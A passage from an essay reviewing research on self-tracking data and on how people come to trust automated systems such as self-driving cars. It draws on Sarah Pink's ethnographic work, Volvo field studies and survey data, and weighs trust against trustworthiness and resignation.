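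Inaccurate data can matter more when riders collect it for somebody else. In *Unpacking a citizen self tracking device*, Tironi and Valderrama (2017) studied a bicycle tracker that a citizens' project in Santiago de Chile designed to help officials plan cycling infrastructure. Breakdowns, forgetfulness and the cyclists' own reinterpretations overwhelmed the attempt to quantify their trips. A commuter in Melbourne could fill in missing rides from memory, but similar gaps may lead a planner in Santiago to put a cycle lane in the wrong street.

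### Three beers out of five

Richard had also used a Weight Watchers app to record what he ate and drank, and he made the data inaccurate himself. He estimated that he drank five beers the evening before he met Fors, but he entered three. He gave up food tracking when he started to cheat too much. He explained that he already knew he cheated, but *seeing* it in the app was worse.

On the self-improvement hypothesis, facing his drinking through the app should have led Richard to drink less. Instead, he got rid of the app. Fors and colleagues see his discomfort as a kind of learning because it drew his attention to something he usually left unspoken. That may be so, but it's hard to tell this kind of learning from avoidance without knowing what he then did about his beer drinking.

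Food tracking had the opposite effect on Jens. When he had to work late at home, he put four sweets on the kitchen scale, entered 15 grams in his app, laid them beside the computer and ate them one at a time. "This control makes me feel so good," he said. He valued the sweets more that way. An error of a gram or two would not have reduced his pleasure, which came from weighing the sweets and waiting between them.

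The most dramatic case is harder to interpret. Chris Dancy, an American known as "the most connected man in the world", once had about 20,000 things measuring his life. In 2015 he took off all his sensors for a ten-day silent Buddhist retreat. He told Pink that taking them off was effortless, but putting them back on was terrible for the first couple of days, and he could "feel the data". However, he was also leaving a place without clocks or books for San Francisco, where he noticed how distracted and sad everyone looked. That change might have made him feel heavy even without the sensors.

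### Looking forward to looking back

Many participants looked forward to going back through their data later, although Fors and her co-authors had expected people to track themselves with a future body in mind. Josefine, who called herself very goal-focused, named every run so that she could find it again and relive it. Eva, a physical education teacher, went through the map of a 20-kilometre run on which she had guided a visually impaired friend. She could point to the exact spot where her friend fell, on an uphill stretch where Eva had forgotten to warn her that the ground was slippery. When the map and her memory disagreed, Eva trusted her memory. For this purpose, the map only has to be accurate enough to prompt the memory.

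A few designers had the same use in mind. The Narrative Clip was a small camera worn on clothes that took a picture every 30 seconds. Its inventor had lost both parents to cancer and found that the family albums had pictures of birthdays and excursions but hardly any of breakfasts. His company dissolved itself in 2016.

Sara Riggare, a doctoral student in health informatics, tracks herself to manage her Parkinson's disease. She sees her neurologist for about an hour a year and looks after herself for the remaining 8,765 hours, taking her medication and observing its effects. She stresses intuition and skill over gadgets, and says that "you have to hang around with your data". But if she recorded a dose at the wrong hour, she could credit the drug with an improvement that came before it. Fors and colleagues group her with the others as somebody who learns with data, which obscures how much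 more serious a mistake could be for her.

Even accurate data may have no clear meaning. In 2018 Pink interviewed the engineer Kourosh Kalantar-Zadeh, whose team had spent eight years developing a swallowable capsule that measures gases in the gut. It is considerably more accurate than the usual breath test. When he tried one on a stressful day, the readings fluctuated strangely, and he could not say what they showed. He hoped the meaning would become clear once millions of people used the capsule.

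Participants worried less than the researchers expected about who else might use their data. They discussed whether a health insurer's access to their data would help or harm them, but the question was not central to how they pictured their lives. One person joined each platform with a different email address. Christof, a small-business owner in Australia who tracked his steps, sleep and heart rate, felt safe because his data was scattered across many services and only he knew how to put it together. He thought that finding him in it would be like looking for a needle in a haystack, that companies cared about populations anyway, and that nobody could "manipulate my future self".

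This reasoning has two weaknesses. Christof gathered part of his data in Google Calendar, where he had kept his "personal story" for about fifteen years, so one company already held a good deal of it. Elsewhere in the book, Fors and colleagues describe how Apple's health system lets separate apps share steps, weight, blood pressure and about sixty other types of data, which makes the haystack much smaller. The study of Christof describes how he came to feel comfortable but doesn't test whether he was safe.

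Unlike Christof, an insurer has a financial stake in whether the steps are real. Fotopoulou describes Unfit Bits, an art project aimed at insurers that tie premiums to fitness data. Its website offers simple tricks for faking an active life. One of its creators, Surya Mattu, points out that a fitness tracker is essentially an accelerometer, a sensor that registers movement. It cannot distinguish a policyholder's walk from anything else that shakes it in the right way.

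## How do people come to trust data and automated systems?

Pink argues that people come to feel comfortable with a whole situation, mostly through routine, and that this feeling lets them carry on without knowing how things will turn out. She calls this feeling everyday trust, and distinguishes it from a judgement about a particular device. Her account grew out of work on data anxieties, which are the worries, niggles and awkward trade-offs that come with having data in everyday life.

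In the 2018 article of that name, Pink and colleagues write that people's use of data is often "chaotic and muddled" and part of a wider uncertainty about what will happen next. They ask why data is still valuable to people, and what kinds of hope and trust allow that value to grow.

### From uncertainty to carrying on

Pink developed her account of trust over several texts, which together suggest four steps. The order of these steps is a reconstruction, and the student who keeps her thesis in a cloud folder is an invented example.

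1. The outcome is uncertain. The student doesn't know whether the file will open tomorrow. *Data anxieties* starts from this kind of uncertainty.
2. Routine makes the situation feel manageable. The file has opened every morning for a year. This step comes from "Trust, ethics and automation", Pink's chapter in *Everyday Automation*, a collection that Pink, Berg and colleagues (2022) edited. She describes trust there as a sensation that people often achieve by getting through ordinary routines.
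3. People improvise safeguards. The student emails herself a copy every Friday. The geographer Carl Bonner-Thompson (2023), in *Trusting data*, credits this step to *Data anxieties*: people use tactics to secure their data so that living with the uncertainty feels "alright".
4. They go on. The student keeps writing. In the 2022 chapter, Pink connects trust with the moments in which "we slip over the edge of the present into the future".

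The weekly copy suggests that the student doesn't entirely trust the cloud company, but she feels all right about the whole arrangement of folder, copy and habit, much as Magnus trusted his golf band together with his own eye. Pink therefore follows the anthropologist Alberto Corsín Jiménez in rejecting theories that treat trust as a transaction between two parties, such as a person and a machine.

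Pink, Lanzeni and Horst link trust to hope, citing Esther Oluffa Pedersen and Sune Liisberg's introduction to a 2015 collection of dialogues between anthropology and philosophy. Both concern an outcome that nobody knows yet, but people can hope for things they don't expect. A commuter can hope for light traffic and still leave half an hour early. In her 2022 chapter, Pink still focuses on the future, calling trust an "anticipatory" feeling, but says little about hope.

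Pink takes the phrase "confidence based on familiarity" from the sociologist Morten Frederiksen. Niklas Luhmann used the word "trust" more narrowly, for cases where people choose one course over another knowing they may regret it. He would call someone who leaves home each morning without a weapon confident rather than trusting, because they never consider the alternative. By that standard, much of what Pink describes is confidence, and it is hard to call it trust where people have no alternative to consider.

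### Can engineers put ethics into a car?

In the same chapter, Pink criticises a line of reasoning she finds throughout industry, government and engineering. The reasoning is that if engineers identify human values and build them into a machine, people will trust it and therefore use it, and society will get the promised benefits, such as safer roads. She calls this approach "extractivist" because it treats ethics and trust like commodities that companies can extract from the public and invest in machines.

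Pink's best-known example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment at MIT that collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Participants chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Pink objects that hardly anyone will face such a choice, and that the dilemma won't determine whether someone gets into a self-driving car. She is probably right, but the experiment measured what people think a car should do, and programmers may need an answer even if the case almost never arises.

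She also discusses a World Economic Forum proposal for charging electric cars. A machine-learning assistant would learn whether the owner cares most about cost, convenience or range, and schedule charging accordingly. Pink points out that people have other priorities, such as caring for someone. A father with a sick child may want a full battery tonight whatever it costs. This is a good objection to a three-option menu, although a designer could address much of it with an override button.

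Pink criticizes how researchers have studied trust. Kaspar Raats, Fors and Pink reviewed 258 articles on trust in automation and self-driving vehicles from 1991 to 2019. Most of this research relied on laboratory experiments and questionnaires, and it usually treated trust as something that develops between one person and one machine.

Pink is less consistent about surveys. In 2020 the American Automobile Association reported that 12 per cent of drivers would trust riding in a self-driving car and 28 per cent didn't know how they felt. She writes that such surveys "rarely reveal how people truly feel", then uses this result as evidence that the technology is out of step with everyday life.

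### Five families and a hidden driver

Pink's own evidence about cars comes mainly from a project with Volvo Cars and Halmstad University between 2016 and 2018. *Human Expectations and Experiences of Autonomous Driving* (Rydström, Pink and colleagues, 2018) describes the project's main studies. The researchers visited 15 commuters at home and rode to work with them. Most of the commuters would have given up their car before their smartphone. The researchers also followed a Swedish forum of Tesla enthusiasts for ten months.

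Five families used a Volvo research car as their main car for a year and a half. The car was meant to drive itself, but the law and technical problems prevented this. In many situations the car could keep its speed, distance and lane, but the driver remained fully responsible. Researchers came to dinner or coffee at the start and asked the families to draw their usual routes on a map. A couple of months after the cars arrived, the researchers rode along on the drive to work.

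At first the families expected the car to make life simpler and more relaxed, but worried whether they could trust it and whether they would forget how to drive. By the time of the shared drives, the car's automated functions had become part of their routines. They had also found tricks, such as changing the car's set following distance to let another driver merge or to keep them out. Lindgren, Fors and colleagues (2020), in *Anticipatory experience in everyday autonomous driving*, call the families' experience "shifting" because it changed as the car's features did.

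According to Pink's chapter, trust in the automated features varied between participants and between stretches of road on the same journey. Fors, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupting Intelligent Mobilities Systems*, look back on ten years of this research and add that people were sometimes embarrassed when the car broke the unwritten rules of traffic. A driver might be sure that the car won't crash and still switch off the automation because it is annoying everyone behind. A questionnaire only about whether the car feels safe would miss this.

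In another study, participants sat in a Volvo XC90 on a test track and read, ate or worked while the car seemed to drive itself. A hidden person was operating it, a setup researchers call a Wizard of Oz test. The participants trusted the car, and three members of the project published a paper called "Drivers quickly trust autonomous cars".

This result fits Pink's view that trust depends on the surroundings. The participants were on a closed track, in a car from a company known for safety, with researchers who presumably meant them no harm. But they may also have judged the driving, which was good because a hidden person was doing it. The test can't separate these explanations, and none of the project's studies involved a car that could drive without a human. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, so researchers could repeat the work with no human driver in the car.

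Volvo's staff found the research difficult to use. At the first workshop, the researchers presented detailed accounts of everyday life, but the developers needed hard requirements. One interaction designer later called the event a "shock" and said of research papers, "I fall asleep within five minutes". The researchers then turned their findings into card games, exhibitions and short films that developers could discuss more informally.

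The project also brings Pink's position closer to that of the engineers she criticises. Rydström and colleagues say the project offers insights into creating "the circumstances for humans' trust" through design. Pink denies that a carmaker can build trust into a product, but she doesn't deny that it can create conditions in which people are likely to feel trust. A company could use knowledge of those conditions to sell a car that doesn't deserve people's trust.

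### From trustworthy technology to trusted futures

In their short book *Can We Trust Technology?* (2025), Pink and Emma Quilty, who writes about technology, power and gender, draw on ethnographic research with people who develop technologies and people who use them. They question whether the technology industry can produce trustworthy technologies and whether users will ever truly trust them. Instead, they ask what would make a possible future feel trusted. In *Meet the Author*, Pink says this means that people feel, for instance, "confident, safe, included and in control" in the places where they live.

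This question is useful partly because its answer need not include the product. Suppose older people in a suburb have trouble getting to the doctor. Asking how to make them trust a self-driving car assumes that the car is the solution, whereas asking what would make them feel safe and included might lead to a better bus service.

Pink says it would be naive to treat trusted futures as a template for design. One difficulty is that people's feelings conflict. A blind woman may feel more in control if driverless taxis use her street, while her neighbour feels less safe letting his children play there. Somebody has to choose between them, and the definition gives no rule for choosing. The definition is also based on feelings, which can be mistaken, as Christof's confidence in his scattered data may have been.

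### Does the system deserve to be trusted?

Philosophers separate trust from trustworthiness, which is whether a person, organisation or system deserves trust. In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018, cited in Amrute, Caplan and colleagues' *Trust Issues*), Onora O'Neill argues that people need to trust what is trustworthy and distrust what isn't, and that more trust isn't a sensible aim in itself. The engineers John Lee and Katrina See (cited by Rydström and colleagues) similarly argue for "appropriate reliance", meaning that people should depend on an automated system only as far as its abilities justify. The driver quoted in the title of Nordhoff and Hagenzieker's *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'* (2024) admits to going beyond that limit.

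Familiarity is a poor guide to rare dangers. Suppose a driver commutes for 18 months, or about 660 trips, and the car never does anything dangerous. If the chance of a dangerous failure is *p* on each trip, and the trips are independent, the chance of 660 safe trips in a row is

(1 − p)^660.

This stays above 5 per cent as long as *p* is below about 1 in 220. So at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the driver's experience can't rule out a car that does something dangerous about twice a year. By then the driver may well have stopped paying attention. *Trust in self driving cars* (Pink, Raats and colleagues, 2018) describes the car as always unfinished. Software updates weaken the driver's evidence further, because part of the safe record may belong to an earlier version.

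Pink's best defence is that she explains how trust comes about without recommending it. Anyone who wants to stop drivers from trusting a dangerous car needs such an explanation. She also agrees with Judith Simon and Gernot Rieder that trust depends on the morality of the people and organisations behind a technology, so testing the machine alone isn't enough. When drivers' trust rises and falls along a road, they may be doing what Lee and See want, relaxing on the motorway and watching closely at roadworks. Researchers could check this by comparing the places where drivers relax with a log of where the system makes mistakes.

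None of this supports Pink's stronger claim that researchers' emphasis on making technologies trustworthy is "erroneous". She would prefer research on how automated systems can become part of ethical and just surroundings. But one proposal she criticises would record electric-car charging on a blockchain, a shared ledger that the customer, the property owner and the charging company can all inspect. Even if the ledger changed nobody's feelings, it would make false billing easier to detect. Pink has a good case that trustworthy design is not enough to make people trust a system, but people need trustworthy design whether or not they feel trust.

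### Trust or resignation?

People may also keep using digital systems because they see no alternative. The media scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow describe this as digital resignation, in which people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. Institutions can often use a system without people's trust. Amrute and colleagues observe that an AI system often only has to be useful to the institution that uses it. If an employer screens applications with software, an applicant who distrusts it can only apply elsewhere.

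Bonner-Thompson found something like resignation among five white, middle-class gay men recruited in Brighton and Hove in 2021. He asked them to draw a map of where they thought their data went, and three also kept a diary. Charlie said of companies such as Apple and Google, "I don't trust them at all", but kept using his phone. Jake compared agreeing to website cookies to giving away a limb. He expected to die in about fifty years and hoped his data would improve healthcare in the meantime.

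Bonner-Thompson contrasts the men in Brighton with the people in *Data anxieties*, who used tactics of their own. The men relied more on the protection they felt as white, middle-class men, but were more anxious where their sexuality was involved. Jason, a healthcare professional, sent naked pictures only "from the neck down". Bonner-Thompson also reports a Danish study by David Mathieu and Jannie Hartley-Møller, whose participants distrusted media companies but preferred not to confront what the companies did with data, because doing so might disrupt their routines. Routine can therefore help people avoid thinking about how their data is used, as well as make them feel comfortable with it.

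Pink could reply that Charlie distrusts Google but trusts the situation, because he feels fine about taking out his phone. That may be true. But if carrying on counts as trust whatever people say about it, no observation could ever count against her account. Other observations could help to tell trust from resignation:

| Observation | What trust predicts | What resignation predicts |
|---|---|---|
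| A rival offers the same service without collecting data, and switching is free | The person sees little reason to leave | The person leaves |
| The person guesses what the company does with the data | Something acceptable | Something objectionable |
| The company turns out to have sold users' records | Surprise and a sense of betrayal | "Of course they did" |
| The person stops taking precautions | They no longer seem necessary | They never seemed to work |

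Judging by his interview, Charlie looks resigned. Jason doesn't fit either column well, because he expects trouble but still thinks a precaution will help. Ethnographers could collect most of these observations, although the free switch would need an experiment. Writing exercises like those Watson and Lupton (2026) used in *Data Feelings* might also help people explain whether they feel reassured or have given up.

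### What surveys add

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66 per cent used AI regularly but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. Therefore at least 20 per cent, and possibly as many as 54 per cent, used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

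American results allow an even wider range. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) describes a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of these respondents used chatbots and 59 per cent did not trust companies to manage AI responsibly, so between 8 and 49 per cent did both. Calculating the actual share would require each respondent's answers to both questions.

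These figures suggest that using a system doesn't prove trust in it, but they don't prove resignation either. Someone can use a chatbot to plan a holiday, check the train times elsewhere and feel neither trusting nor trapped. However, The New Times also reports that 66 per cent of those asked relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. Some of them may rely on systems they say they don't trust.

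Surveys ask many people the same general question, so researchers can compare answers across countries and years. The answers don't show whether a respondent was thinking of a chatbot or a car, or what they had to lose. An ethnographer can observe how confident one driver is on the motorway and then at roadworks, and what the driver does next, but can't tell how common that pattern is. The two methods can also give conflicting results for the same person. For example, a man who says he is unwilling to trust AI may still let his car keep its lane every morning. Researchers could ask drivers like him the survey question once a month, ride to work with them the same week, and compare both results with the car's record of whether the driver or the car was steering.
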